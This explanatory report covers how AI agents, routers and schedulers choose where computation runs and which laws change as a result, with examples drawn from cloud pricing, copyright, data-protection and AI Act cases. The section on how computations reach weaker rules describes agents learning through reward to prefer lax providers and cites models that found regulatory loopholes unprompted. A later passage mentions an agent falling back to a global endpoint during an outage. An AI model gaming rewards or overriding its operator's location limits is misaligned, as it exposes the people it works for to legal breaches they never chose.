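# AI Agents That Choose Where to Compute, and the Risk of Jurisdiction Shopping

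## What does it mean for an AI agent to choose where to compute?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, with little human direction between steps. Each step needs compute, the processing power that trains or runs AI models, mostly on specialised chips. Most organisations that use agents rent it from a compute provider, usually a cloud company with data centres in many countries. A task started in one country may therefore run in another, and software increasingly chooses the country where it runs.

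Where an agent computes can affect which laws apply. Some legal duties depend on where the machine is, others on where the customer is or where people use the result. Lawyers use the term "connecting factor" for the fact that makes a country's law apply. If the connecting factor is the machine's location, an agent that picks a machine in another country for price or speed also changes which country's law applies. Jurisdiction shopping means choosing a place because its rules are weaker or less enforced; many authors call it regulatory arbitrage. Companies have long done this, but there is little direct evidence that agents do, and much of the concern about them rests on inference.

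### From the operator to the data centre

An imaginary lender in Frankfurt uses an agent to review loan applications. The lender is the operator, the organisation that deploys the agent and for which the agent acts. To read an application, the agent sends a request to a language model. The request may pass through a router, software that sends each request or job to one of several models, providers or regions. A region is a provider's named group of data centres in one area, which a customer can select. The provider accepts the request and one of its data centres runs it.

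The lender chooses first, and its choice of provider limits where the model can run. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lets customers of its own programming interface run a model either in the United States or under "global", the default, which allows any available geography. Anthropic's *Data residency* page lists no European option. The lender could instead go through Bedrock, the model-hosting service of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, which has profiles that keep requests inside the EU.

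Several settings in an Anthropic account control where computation happens, some more strictly than others. An administrator can list the geographies a workspace may use, and a request for any other fails with an error. The lender can also pin one agent to a geography, and change the pin when a session starts. The administrator can set a default geography too, but it holds only if the code that writes the requests doesn't override it. If the agent writes that code, the list of allowed geographies is the safer control.

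Under a global setting, nobody at the lender picks the country. On Bedrock, the provider's software selects the region, and it can select regions the customer never enabled in its account. AWS logs the region where each request ran, so the customer can find out afterwards.

So far, agents have had little influence over where they themselves run, but they have more over where the jobs they start run. SkyPilot, an open-source tool that launches jobs across many clouds, comes with instructions for coding agents on how to use it. An engineer can ask an agent in plain language to find the cheapest machine with eight chips of a given type across four providers, or to use AWS when the company's own cluster is full.

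In one trial, SkyPilot's developers gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 16 chips and the task of improving a small model's training script. It submitted about 910 experiments over about eight hours. It worked out from its results, without being told, that three of the chips were faster than the rest, and began to screen ideas on the slower chips and confirm the best ones on the faster chips. The agent allocated compute on its own initiative, and its reason was speed. It did not choose between countries, since all the chips sat in two clusters that the developers had set up beforehand. But SkyPilot takes the cheapest option available if the job file names no provider.

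Language models are also too slow and expensive to make every placement themselves. *HELIOS* (2026), a system for placing services across several clouds, gives the example of 200 services, each reconsidered every five minutes, which requires 57,600 decisions a day. Asking a frontier model each time would cost roughly $500 to $1,000 a day, more than the $240 to $520 for the rented capacity itself. The language model in *HELIOS* instead writes a placement program of about 40 lines in advance, and that program makes each decision in microseconds. "The agent chose the region" can therefore mean either that a model weighed the options at that moment or that a program applied rules a model had written earlier.

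### Which place counts

The data centre is only one of the places involved. The lender is in Frankfurt, but the provider's headquarters, the applicants and the stored files may each be in a different country. Anthropic has separate settings for where data is stored and where the model runs, and the only storage option at present is the United States. *Enable US-only inference for your organization*, Anthropic's help page for business customers, adds that the US-only setting does not affect connected services such as Slack or Google Drive, which process data on their own infrastructure. An agent that calls ten outside tools may therefore be computing in several countries that its operator's settings do not cover.

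Security work on agents has mostly overlooked where the model runs. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026), which draws on practice in regulated finance, observes that the usual lists of threats treat the model as a fixed resource and leave out the legal consequences of its physical location. In the deployments it describes, systems could not go live without proof of where customer data went at each hop.

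Governments can claim authority over a data centre because it is on their territory or because one of their companies runs it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies ran 18% of them, but 48% when weighted by investment. The weighted figure is rough because it uses investment as a proxy for computing capacity, and because the researchers could not identify the operator of about half the projects. A job moved out of the United States may well still run in an American company's data centre, within reach of American law. The EU's AI Act applies to systems whose output people use in the EU, wherever the machine is. Moving a computation therefore changes only the legal duties that depend on the machine's location.

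Where an agent can compute also depends on whether it is training a model or running one. Training produces a model from data, while running it, which engineers call inference, uses the finished model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains that training is the most compute-intensive part of development. At the frontier, it takes thousands of chips working as a single system, which only some places can host. Inference can be split into separate requests, each of which could in principle go to a different country. Most of what an agent does is inference, although the SkyPilot trial shows that agents can also start training runs, at least small ones.

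### How a computation ends up under weaker rules

A computation can arrive in a place with weaker rules by accident, through learning, or because the operator wants it there.

An agent can end up choosing a jurisdiction by accident, because of price alone. AWS advertises savings of about 10% on requests that may run anywhere in the world, compared with those confined to one geography. Anthropic charges 1.1 times its standard rate to keep requests in the United States. Software told to minimise cost will take the unrestricted option whenever it is allowed to, and the request then runs wherever there is capacity. This is not jurisdiction shopping in the strict sense, because the rules played no part in the choice, and the request could just as well run in a country with stricter rules. Countries with weak rules would be favoured only if those rules made compute cheaper or quicker to get, which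 is plausible for some rules and unproven for most.

In the learned route, an agent comes to prefer certain providers through training. Suppose a developer rewards an agent for finishing jobs, and jobs finish more often with providers that ask fewer questions about the customer. Training then strengthens the agent's habit of using those providers. This can happen without the agent having any concept of law or anyone intending it. The nearest evidence comes from simulations in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026), where models trained by trial and reward discovered regulatory loopholes without being instructed to look for them. The simulations did not test the choice of where to compute.

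The directed route is familiar, except that an agent carries out the instruction. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold recount in *AI regulation* how Google, when it launched Google Books, made sure the scanning took place in the United States. American copyright law has a fair-use defence, and Google won there. European copyright law is territorial, so it did not cover the scanning, yet readers in Europe could use the service. People at Google made that choice, but an operator today could instruct an agent to do the same, either explicitly or through a vaguer request, such as one for compute "without the paperwork".

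The log entry looks the same in all these cases because it records where a job ran but not why. The cases need different remedies. A setting can prevent an accident. A learned preference calls for testing because the operator may not know about it. If the operator wants the weaker rules, settings the operator controls won't help, so any check has to come from the provider or the state.

### Avoidance and evasion

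Avoidance means arranging one's affairs so that a duty never applies, while evasion means breaking a duty that does apply, usually while hiding the fact. The Frankfurt lender would be engaging in avoidance if it trained an experimental model abroad, on data it may lawfully export, to escape a rule that covers only machines in Germany. Opening a cloud account under a false name to get around an identity check would be evasion. The global default is neither, because a lender whose files leave Europe that way has not deliberately evaded anything, though it may still have broken the law.

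The line between avoidance and evasion is less clear than this suggests. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) borrow the word "avoision" for conduct that follows the letter of a law but defeats its purpose, and saves money. In one of their examples, Chrysler imported a 2001 car as a passenger vehicle to get a tax break, then removed the rear seats so that it counted as a light truck under looser environmental rules. The EU's AI Act gives firms reason to try something similar, because compliance is expensive and evasion risks large fines. Yew and colleagues cite estimates of up to €400,000 to bring some systems into compliance, and penalties for breaking the Act run up to €35 million or 7% of global revenue. The Act was still new when they wrote, and they found little documentation of firms doing this.

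Lancieri and colleagues use "evasion" whenever a company moves to a country with lighter rules but still hopes to serve its old market. Google's lawful scanning is therefore evasion by their definition, but avoidance in this report's terms.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that legal systems do not recognise AI software as an actor in its own right. Liability usually falls on developers, deployers or operators, so whether an agent's choice of region is lawful depends on the duties of the people and companies behind it.

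### Why governments use compute as a point of control

Sastry and colleagues argue for governing AI through compute because chips are physical objects, whereas anyone can copy data, algorithms and finished models at almost no cost. Large data centres draw a lot of power and are hard to hide. Suppliers can refuse to deliver chips or cut off customers, and officials can measure and report amounts of compute. A small number of firms also dominate the key steps in making the chips. Rented compute can be counted too. A census reported in ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* found 225 cloud regions, of which 132 had AI chips, in 33 countries. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) add in *Governing Through the Cloud* that compute providers already hold billing records and basic data on how customers use the hardware, so they can keep records for regulators, verify what customers report and, in some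 cases, refuse service.

This literature was written about companies. When Heim and colleagues warn that AI activity could migrate to countries with less oversight, they mean the activity of AI firms. Nussbaum's *Offshore* (2023) compared the coming trade to shell companies and to ships that fly the flag of Panama or Liberia, and it too was about firms with lawyers and consultants. As recently as March 2026, United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* likened AI developers to merchants who docked a few miles down the coast to avoid a king's tax.

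Researchers have only recently applied the idea of jurisdiction shopping to AI agents, and earlier conclusions about companies may not hold for them. Lancieri and colleagues judge that companies fairly rarely relocate to escape regulation, partly because governments can respond by extending their laws abroad. Moving also costs a company money, while an agent that rents chips by the hour avoids almost all of that cost and could choose a new location for every job. However, an agent can normally go only where its operator has an account and a means of payment. Qu and colleagues argue that regulation tied to a location may work less well against agents that earn their own money and copy themselves from one provider to another, but they describe such agents as a future possibility. Today's agents run on compute that a human operator supplies.

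*Resourced Authority* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the same dependence. A deployed agent uses tokens (the units of text a model processes), running time and tool calls, all of which providers meter. The paper proposes a signed licence for an agent's compute, so that outside stakeholders could halt the agent by withholding the licence. It limits the proposal to agents whose effects are reversible and fall on a definable group of people, and concedes that a commercial platform might not adopt it unless a regulator required it.

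## How is the place of a computation chosen in practice?

Software reaches a hosted model through an endpoint, a network address that accepts requests and returns answers. The endpoint largely determines where a request can run. Some endpoints keep requests in one region, others keep them within a larger area such as the EU, and global ones let the provider use whichever data centre has spare capacity. For bigger jobs, such as training, customers rent whole machines, and a scheduler can choose the region or move the job while it runs.

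### Choosing a region by hand

On Azure, Microsoft's cloud, a customer who sets up a model picks a deployment type, which determines where Microsoft runs the requests. A regional deployment runs in one region, a data-zone deployment runs anywhere in Microsoft's US or EU zone, and a global deployment runs in any Azure region. Global deployments start with the highest throughput limits and get new models first, so a customer who insists on one region may wait longer for a model and get less capacity.

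A cloud provider may not guarantee that a request is processed in the region the customer picks. Under Google Cloud's *Where your data lives and is processed*, a request sent to us-central1, a region in Iowa, is guaranteed only to stay in the United States. In Europe, some models are guaranteed to run inside France or Germany when the customer picks a region there, while others may run anywhere in the EU. As of May 2026, Google Cloud gave no guarantee of location for some regional endpoints that served older models, including those in the Middle East.

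In July 2026, customers of Claude on Azure could deploy the model in Sweden and get a European address, but the deployment type was global, so the model could run in the United States or elsewhere. InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) quotes a consultant whose client, a large Dutch bank, had barred Anthropic's models on Azure for that reason. OpenAI's models on Azure did have an EU data zone, so the bank's choice of location depended on which company's model it wanted.

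Sometimes the model is not available in any permitted place. One Google customer complained in a forum post, *US Regions critical (not global endpoint)*, that Google offered Gemini 3.0 and 3.1 only through the global endpoint, which ruled them out for a firm that must keep its data in the United States. Such a firm can use an older model or go to another provider.

### Letting the provider choose

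Even with a global endpoint, the customer sends the request to a particular region, which AWS calls the source, and Bedrock forwards it to a destination region. AWS's *Supported Regions and models for inference profiles* lists the possible destinations for each profile the customer can name in the request. An EU profile has a fixed list of regions, while a global profile includes every commercial AWS region. For requests from Zurich, AWS picks the destination based on current capacity and performance, and forwarding the request adds a measurable network delay.

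According to AWS's *Global cross-Region inference*, the price of a request depends on its source region, wherever it is processed, so the customer's bill doesn't show where the request went. An agent on Bedrock can therefore compare the price of a global option with that of a geographically confined one, but it can't compare the price of processing in, say, Mumbai and Frankfurt. Google Cloud tells customers with location requirements to avoid its global endpoint because they "can't control or know" which region will process a request when they send it.

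Google also has endpoints that cover the whole United States or the whole EU. When one region is under heavy load, Google Cloud passes the request to the next available region in the same area. This gives the customer some of the reliability of a global endpoint while keeping the request within the United States or the EU.

The easiest option is often the global one, as with Anthropic's default. On Azure, customers can call a model by name without deploying it, a feature Microsoft calls instant access and recommends for getting started and for prototypes. Those requests may run in any Azure region. An agent told to get a model working quickly could reasonably use instant access, and would then give up control of the location without having considered it.

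### What it costs to stay in one place

Anthropic's 10% premium for US-only processing is typical. OpenAI and Google charge developers the same premium to confine processing to a particular area. OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, applies it to regional endpoints for models released since 5 March 2026. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists separate prices for global and non-global use. The table gives standard prices in late November 2026, in dollars per million tokens. The Claude figures come from Anthropic's *Pricing*.

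| Model | Anywhere: input / output | Confined: input / output |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.00 / 40.00 | 8.80 / 44.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 8.00 / 40.00 | 8.80 / 44.00 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 3.00 / 15.00 | 3.30 / 16.50 |

Google charged the same for both kinds of endpoint until it introduced the premium in July 2026. A likely reason for the premium is that a provider confined to one country cannot use idle chips in another, though the price lists include no explanation.

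OpenAI includes residency at no extra cost in its ChatGPT plans for large companies and universities, but as of June 2026 those plans' residency options did not cover Codex, its coding agent. Developers who build agents on the programming interface do pay the premium, and an agent can use many tokens in one task.

### Routers that pick a provider

Several companies may host the same model, especially if its weights are public, and a router chooses among them. OpenRouter, which gives developers access to models from many providers through one account, documents in detail how it makes this choice.

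OpenRouter first removes providers that don't meet the customer's strict requirements. A customer can set a maximum price, name the only providers it will accept, or exclude those that collect user data. By default, OpenRouter allows providers that store data and may train on it.

The router then compares the remaining providers on recent traffic. It estimates what each would charge, given how often the provider can reuse earlier work and the usual mix of input and output. It also measures how soon answers start and how fast they arrive, how often the provider rejects requests for lack of capacity, how often requests fail, and whether the model's tool calls are well formed. It uses this comparison to assign each provider a share of the traffic, then picks one at random in proportion to those shares. If the request fails, it picks again from the rest.

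The router sends a small share of requests even to providers that compare badly, so that it can detect any improvement. It does not measure location, so without a geographic limit, a provider in any country can receive some of an agent's requests, even if it is neither the cheapest nor the fastest.

Customers on business plans can keep processing within the EU or the US by sending requests to OpenRouter's address for that region. A customer can also name a provider's endpoint in a particular region. Naming only the provider is not enough, because "google-vertex", for example, lets the router use any of that provider's regions.

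### Schedulers that move whole jobs

SkyPilot, the multi-cloud tool from the previous section, works with rented machines. According to *Final Report for CHESS* (2024), which describes tools for scientific computing, the user lists what a job needs and whether to minimise time, cost or both. SkyPilot looks up prices and availability in a database that covers each provider's regions, and picks the best match. It searches every zone, region and cloud the user has access to, and tries another location if its first choice has no machines free. It can later move a long job to another region or provider.

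Moving between regions can save much more than the 10% at stake with hosted models. *SkyNomad* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheduler for jobs that can pause, such as training runs and large batches of inference. The scheduler uses spot machines, spare capacity that providers rent at a third to a tenth of the normal price but can take back at any time. Spot prices for the same machine differed by up to a factor of five between regions, and a price could change by a factor of 1.7 within 12 days.

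Availability varied just as much. Li and colleagues tracked groups of 16 machines, each with one Nvidia H100 chip, in 13 Google locations for a week. In one Belgian location, a group typically lasted under an hour before Google reclaimed at least one machine. In one Delhi location, it lasted more than 20 hours, but machines there cost four times as much as in the cheapest region. Few regions lost their machines at the same time, so if a job could use about six regions, at least one of them nearly always had capacity.

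At each point the scheduler decides whether to stay, wait for a better offer, move to another region, or pay the full price for a machine the provider won't take back. Moving costs money because the job's saved state has to be copied to the new region. For one mid-sized training job, copying about 500 gigabytes cost roughly $10 from the United States to Europe or $40 from Asia to the United States. A move pays off only if the hourly saving, multiplied by the hours of useful work expected in the new region, exceeds the cost of moving. If the American region were $4 an hour cheaper than the Asian one, the job would have to run there for more than ten hours after restarting for the move to save money.

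In tests on real clouds, the scheduler cut costs by a factor of 1.25 to 3.96 compared with earlier systems while meeting its deadlines. It chooses where to run a job based on price, availability, how long machines last and the cost of moving, none of which depends on a country's law. A job placed this way could run in several jurisdictions in a week.

Schedulers can also use carbon intensity, the amount of carbon dioxide emitted per unit of electricity. It differs between grids and changes hourly with wind and sunshine. *The Sky Above The Clouds* (2022), a proposal for software that would let customers use many clouds as one, includes each cloud's carbon footprint among the criteria for placing a job. A carbon-aware scheduler would estimate how much electricity the job needs, multiply that by each region's carbon intensity, and send the job where the result is lowest, or hold it until the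 local grid is cleaner. Sending a job abroad to reduce emissions has the same legal effect as sending it there to save money. An operator with both a carbon target and a location rule needs to decide which takes priority, because the cleanest grid may be in a country the rule excludes.

### The choice as a formula

Routers and schedulers solve roughly the same problem, and one formula covers it. For each place *r*, let *p(r)* be the price of doing the job there, *d(r)* the delay in hours, and *f(r)* the probability that the job fails. Let *v* be the cost to the operator of an hour's delay, and *L* the cost of a failure. The software then chooses the place that minimises

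*p(r) + v × d(r) + f(r) × L*, for *r* in *P*

where *P* is the set of permitted places. A carbon-aware scheduler adds one more term for emissions.

The legal rule appears only in *P*. Price, delay and failure can all be measured from outside, and good routers update these measurements within minutes, but somebody has to work out *P* by reading laws and contracts and then write it in a form the software can apply. If *P* is wrong, the software will break the rule however well it optimises the rest.

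If *P* is missing, the software treats every place it can reach as permitted. For SkyPilot, that means every region the user's credentials give access to, unless the user narrows the search. A company can also wrongly believe it has set a limit. Many AWS customers block regions by name across all their accounts, but AWS checks global requests against the value "unspecified" instead of the real destination. A rule that forbids Mumbai by name does not match that value, so a global request may still run there. A rule that forbids everything except a few approved regions does block global requests. If an administrator then adds "unspecified" to the approved values to make global requests work, those requests can run in any commercial region.

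*P* can also go out of date even if the operator changes nothing. In May 2026, Microsoft's EU data zone covered nine countries, including Norway and Switzerland, which are not in the EU. Microsoft reserves the right to add regions within its EU boundary "without prior notice", so an operator that approved the zone after checking each country may later be using one it never checked. AWS never changes the list of destinations in a geographic profile and creates a new profile to include new regions, but its global profile grows as AWS opens regions.

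The third problem is software that treats *P* as a preference. This replaces the limit in the formula with a penalty for every place outside *P*, so a forbidden place is chosen whenever it is better than every permitted place by more than the penalty. OpenRouter offers both hard limits and preferences. If a customer sets a maximum price and no provider meets it, the request fails. If the customer instead lists providers in order of preference, the router tries them in turn and, if none is working, goes on to others unless the customer has switched that off. A lender that lists three European providers first may therefore still have its requests sent outside Europe.

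The difference matters most when the permitted places are full or unavailable. A strict limit stops the job, and operators dislike this, so they add a fallback. *When AI Agents Travel* (Chizhik, 2026) argues that if the European model fails, the agent should queue the work, hand it to a person or use a more restrictive local model, and should never turn to a global endpoint. This causes longer delays, which the operator has to accept in advance. An agent left to handle an outage on its own has good reason to try the global endpoint, since Google recommends it for reducing errors caused by lack of capacity.

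### An illustrative example with three regions

Suppose an agent has to place a training job that needs 1,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). Three regions offer the same chip at $2.60, $2.10 and $1.80 an hour, with equal delay and reliability. The law allows the job to run only in the most expensive region. These figures are invented.

The job costs $2,600 in the lawful region and $1,800 in the cheapest, so obeying the rule costs an extra $800. The software chooses the lawful region if *P* is set correctly, but if *P* is missing, it chooses the cheapest and breaks the law. It also breaks the law if it treats the rule as a preference with a $500 surcharge, because the cheapest region then counts as $2,300, which is still less than $2,600.

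Suppose the operator knows about the rule and considers only the money. If the authorities detect 1% of breaches, the expected penalty is 1% of the fine, so a breach that saves $800 loses money on average only if the fine exceeds $80,000. At a detection rate of 10%, that threshold falls to $8,000, so better detection allows much smaller fines.

Accounting for reliability changes the costs, but the agent would still choose an unlawful region. If interruptions in the cheapest region forced it to repeat work and pay for 1,300 hours, the job would cost $2,340 there, so the agent would choose the middle region at $2,100. The saving would fall to $500 and the necessary fine to $50,000.

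Repeated breaches are harder to deter if the authorities treat them as one offence. An operator that runs 100 such jobs saves $80,000 and, with a 1% chance of detection each time, has about a 63% chance of being caught at least once. A single fine for the whole series would have to exceed about $126,000 to deter the operator. Agents make long series more likely because they can place many small jobs without anyone reviewing each one.

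The price gap is smaller for hosted models. An operator that would spend $1,000 through a global endpoint pays $1,100 to keep the computation in one area. If 1% of violations are detected, a fine above $10,000 outweighs the $100 saved by using the global endpoint.

These thresholds apply to the operator, who would pay the fine. The placement software does not account for the fine. An agent rewarded for low cost will behave the same way whether the fine is $8,000 or $8 million, unless the operator responds to the threat by setting *P* or changing the reward.

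### What agents choose today

People still decide which providers an agent can use, because the accounts belong to them. Agents that pay for compute themselves are a separate case, covered later. When an agent sets up SkyPilot, it reports which clouds are ready and guides the user through setting up credentials for the others, but the user chooses which clouds to use.

People usually fix the geographic settings too, for instance by pinning an agent to a geography on Anthropic's platform. Hermes, an agent framework from Nous Research, reads its routing rules from a file on the user's computer. The user can list allowed and blocked providers in the file and have OpenRouter rank the rest by price, speed or response time. The router or the provider then chooses where to run each request, and the model doing the agent's work may play no part in that choice.

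Agents have more freedom when they launch jobs. With SkyPilot, the agent writes the job file, and it can start hundreds of jobs and restart those that lose their machines, according to SkyPilot's *Agent Skills*. If the user's credentials cover several countries and the user asks only for the cheapest chips, the agent and the scheduler together choose the country. SkyPilot's developers present such requests as an option but give no figures on how often users make them. In their own trial, the agent had no choice of country.

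Hugging Face's *Teaching a coding agent to deploy production endpoints on Amazon SageMaker* (2026) describes a test in which an engineer asked Claude Code to put a small language model on AWS and work out the best way to do it, without mentioning a region. The agent read the region from the AWS settings on the engineer's computer and did not ask about it. Its first attempts failed because the serving software available in that region was too old for the model. Over about 80 minutes and four failed attempts, the agent tried a newer version and then switched to different software. It reported no attempt to move to another region.

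In a second run, Hugging Face gave the agent written instructions for each stage, including one for finding the account and region. This time the agent asked for approval before creating anything that would cost money. Both runs were by one engineer on one account, so they are weak evidence of how agents behave in general. In both, the region came from existing settings. A person had chosen it earlier, possibly for another project, and the agent reused it for a new job without checking whether it was suitable.

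## Which laws change when a computation moves?

Moving a job to another country can remove a legal duty, leave it unchanged or create a new one, depending on what ties the activity to a country's law. Copyright law on training depends mainly on where the copying happens, so a developer can avoid one country's law by training in another. The EU's AI Act depends mainly on where companies sell a system and where people use its output, so moving the computation changes little. Data-protection and export rules often apply because something has crossed a border, in which case the move itself creates the duty.

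### Copyright and the place of training

To train an image model, a developer downloads pictures, stores them and loads temporary copies into the chips' memory. Copyright law lets owners control copying, but each country's law generally covers only copying within its own territory.

The leading British case is *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Getty, which licenses photographs, sued Stability, an English company, in January 2023 over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty alleged that Stability had copied millions of its photographs to train the model, and that some of the model's images infringed its copyright. Some images also carried Getty's watermarks, which Getty called a breach of its trade marks. It also argued that the model itself was an infringing import.

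Stability AI answered Getty Images' claim about training by saying that it had used a cluster of AWS machines outside the United Kingdom. According to the High Court's judgment of 4 November, *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), Stability accepted that at least some pictures from Getty's websites were used in the training, so the two sides disagreed more about where Stability had copied pictures than about whether it had. Stability asked the court to throw out the training claim in July 2023, but the court refused, and the claim went to trial in June 2025. After the witnesses had testified, Getty acknowledged that there was no evidence of training in the UK and dropped the claim shortly before closing submissions. The University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) stresses that the claim failed because of where the computing took place, even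 though Stability was registered in the UK and had developers there.

The court did not rule that training abroad is lawful. It made no finding on where the training took place, because Stability had not asked for one, and it never considered whether training on unlicensed pictures infringes copyright. The judge later dismissed the abandoned claims in a short High Court ruling of 16 December, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025). She recorded in the order that Getty had abandoned them, so that nobody could suggest the court had decided them. But the case shows that a copyright owner who cannot prove that the copying happened in a country has no training claim there.

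Getty tried to get around this with its import claim. Under section 27(3) of the UK's copyright act, an imported article is an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright, wherever it was actually made. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) calls the claim a novel attempt to overcome territoriality. Had it succeeded, any generative model trained on unlicensed works could have infringed copyright when someone downloaded it in the UK.

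The court rejected the claim because Stable Diffusion's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, do not store the pictures. According to Mondaq's summary of the ruling, an "article" can be intangible, but an infringing copy has to be or contain a reproduction of the work. An expert witness pointed out that an early version of the model takes up 3.44 gigabytes, while one of the datasets behind it takes up about 220 terabytes. For now, a company that trains a model abroad can bring it into the UK without secondary infringement if the weights hold no copies, as Managing IP's *Mining the copyright aspects of Getty Images v Stability AI* explains.

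That may change on appeal. The judge gave Getty permission to appeal on all its grounds because reasonable lawyers could disagree about the statute, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that the case went to the Court of Appeal in 2026. If Getty wins, training abroad would no longer protect a developer that offers its weights for download in the UK. It might still protect one that keeps the weights abroad and sells access to them, because Getty based its import claim on downloads. Stability also ran online services from outside the UK that let British customers use the model without downloading anything.

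Getty did better with a claim that depended on where people used the model. It argued that ordinary use in the UK produced images with its watermarks. The court found some trade mark infringement even though the model was trained abroad, and it refused Stability permission to appeal that finding.

A developer that leaves the UK also comes under another country's copyright law. Mills & Reeve's *Getty Images v Stability AI arguments on infringement of copyright* (2025) reports that Getty has refiled its American case in California, where it alleges that the training took place in the United States. The fair-use defence that protected Google Books does not always protect AI training. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld a ruling that Ross Intelligence had infringed copyright by training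 its legal research service on material from Westlaw, a Thomson Reuters product. A developer looking for permissive rules would do better in Japan or Singapore, whose copyright statutes have broad exceptions for analysing works by computer.

Where a finished model runs could matter too. A week after the Getty judgment, the Munich Regional Court held in *GEMA v OpenAI* that a model that had memorised song lyrics contained copies of them. On that view, loading the model's weights onto a machine in Germany could count as copying the lyrics there.

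### Personal data that crosses a border

The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, applies to the Frankfurt lender because the lender is established in the EU, regardless of where the processing takes place (Article 3). If the lender's agent sends loan applications to a model in Virginia, the lender keeps all its existing duties and must also follow Chapter V's rules on transfers.

According to the European Data Protection Board, the body of national regulators, a transfer happens when an organisation subject to the GDPR makes personal data available to a separate organisation outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). The data does not have to be stored abroad. In May 2025 the Irish regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China could open European users' data remotely and the company had not shown that the data had equivalent protection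 there. An agent that sends an application to a model abroad goes further than allowing remote access, because the foreign machine has to receive the text to process it.

The lender has several ways to make a transfer lawful. The simplest is to send the data to a country whose data protection the European Commission has declared adequate, such as Switzerland or Japan. For most other countries, the lender and the provider can sign standard clauses that the Commission has approved. Since the EU Court of Justice's 2020 *Schrems II* ruling, the lender must also check that the destination's laws, particularly on surveillance, would not prevent the provider from honoring those clauses. Exceptions such as explicit consent suit occasional transfers better than an agent's constant stream of requests.

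Norway and Switzerland, both in Microsoft's EU data zone, therefore need different treatment. Sending data to Norway is not a transfer, while sending it to Switzerland is a transfer under an adequacy decision. Neither should cause the lender much trouble. A global endpoint is harder, because the lender needs a valid basis for every country that might receive the request.

The status of the United States is less stable. The Commission's 2023 adequacy decision covers only companies that have joined a certification scheme. The EU's General Court upheld the decision in September 2025, but the Court of Justice had struck down its two predecessors, in 2015 and 2020. If this decision is struck down too, American regions could immediately drop out of *P*, the set of permitted places. An agent can't tell from a region's name whether a transfer is lawful, because that depends partly on which contracts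 its operator has signed.

Data localisation laws require companies to keep certain data in the country. Russia requires companies that collect its citizens' personal data to hold it in databases in Russia. In China, operators of critical infrastructure must store personal and other important data in the country and pass a government security assessment before sending it abroad.

India's central bank has separate rules for storing payment data and processing it. A company may process a payment abroad but must then delete the foreign copy and bring the data back to India within a day. An agent could therefore lawfully use a foreign model to check an Indian payment for fraud, but its operator would break the rule if the provider kept the request in its logs for a month. The operator would have to check how long the provider keeps data as well as where it runs the model.

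### Where people use the output

Article 2 of the AI Act sets out who has to comply, without reference to where the machine is. It covers providers that put a system on the EU market, wherever they are based. Providers are companies that develop a system, or have it developed, and offer it under their own name. The Act also covers deployers, the organisations that use a system, if they are in the EU. Providers and deployers outside the EU are covered too if people use the system's output in the EU. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt conclude in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that most agents count as AI systems under the Act, although most of its duties apply only to high-risk systems.

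The Frankfurt lender is a deployer in the EU, so the Act still applies to it even if its agent runs in Virginia. The Act's rule on output would probably also cover a Singaporean bank that uses an agent to assess applicants in Paris.

The lender's duties depend far more on what the agent does than on where it runs. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent's legal position depends on the field it works in, the actions it takes and the people whose rights those actions affect. They class an accounting agent as high-risk if it assesses creditworthiness, and a recruitment agent as high-risk if it ranks applicants. An agent that reconciles invoices could therefore become high-risk if it started assessing creditworthiness, even if it stayed in the same data centre. The EU has postponed the rules for these uses until December 2027.

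The Act's wording leaves some room for argument about which output counts. Article 2 refers to output used in the EU, while Recital 22, in the Act's preamble, refers to output "intended to be used" there. A foreign company whose output reached the EU through a customer it knew nothing about could cite the recital in its defence. That defence is uncertain, because recitals help courts interpret a law but are not binding on their own. It would also be weak for a company that deliberately served European customers from abroad.

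Article 53 of the Act also requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including owners' right to opt out of automated copying for analysis. Recital 106 extends this to every such company, wherever it copied works for training. The stated reason is that no company should gain an advantage in the EU by training under weaker copyright standards.

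The effect of Recital 106 is unclear. A developer that trained in Japan could argue that EU copyright law does not cover copying there, so a policy of complying with that law required nothing of it in Japan. Yew and colleagues treat the reach of EU copyright law over training abroad as an open question. Even if the duty does cover training abroad, the developer owes it to regulators, and a photographer whose pictures the developer copied in Japan gains no new right to sue for infringement in Europe.

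### Rules that follow the developer

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties and must publish a safety framework. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same revenue threshold but requires reports within 72 hours.

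SB 53 counts the operations used in training wherever they took place, so a Californian company that trains in Norway remains covered. The RAISE Act, as the state legislature passed it in 2025, applied to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. A developer that trained and hosted its model elsewhere would still be covered if it deployed the model in New York. To avoid the law, it would have to give up the New York market, which is a much bigger step than running the computation in another region.

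An operator that only uses a frontier model has no developer duties under these laws, and its agent is very unlikely to create any. A chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second would need about 70 million hours to reach 10²⁶ operations, which would cost about $140 million at $2 an hour. The 1,000-hour training job in the previous section's example would have to be about 70,000 times larger to reach that total.

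### Moving the model out of China

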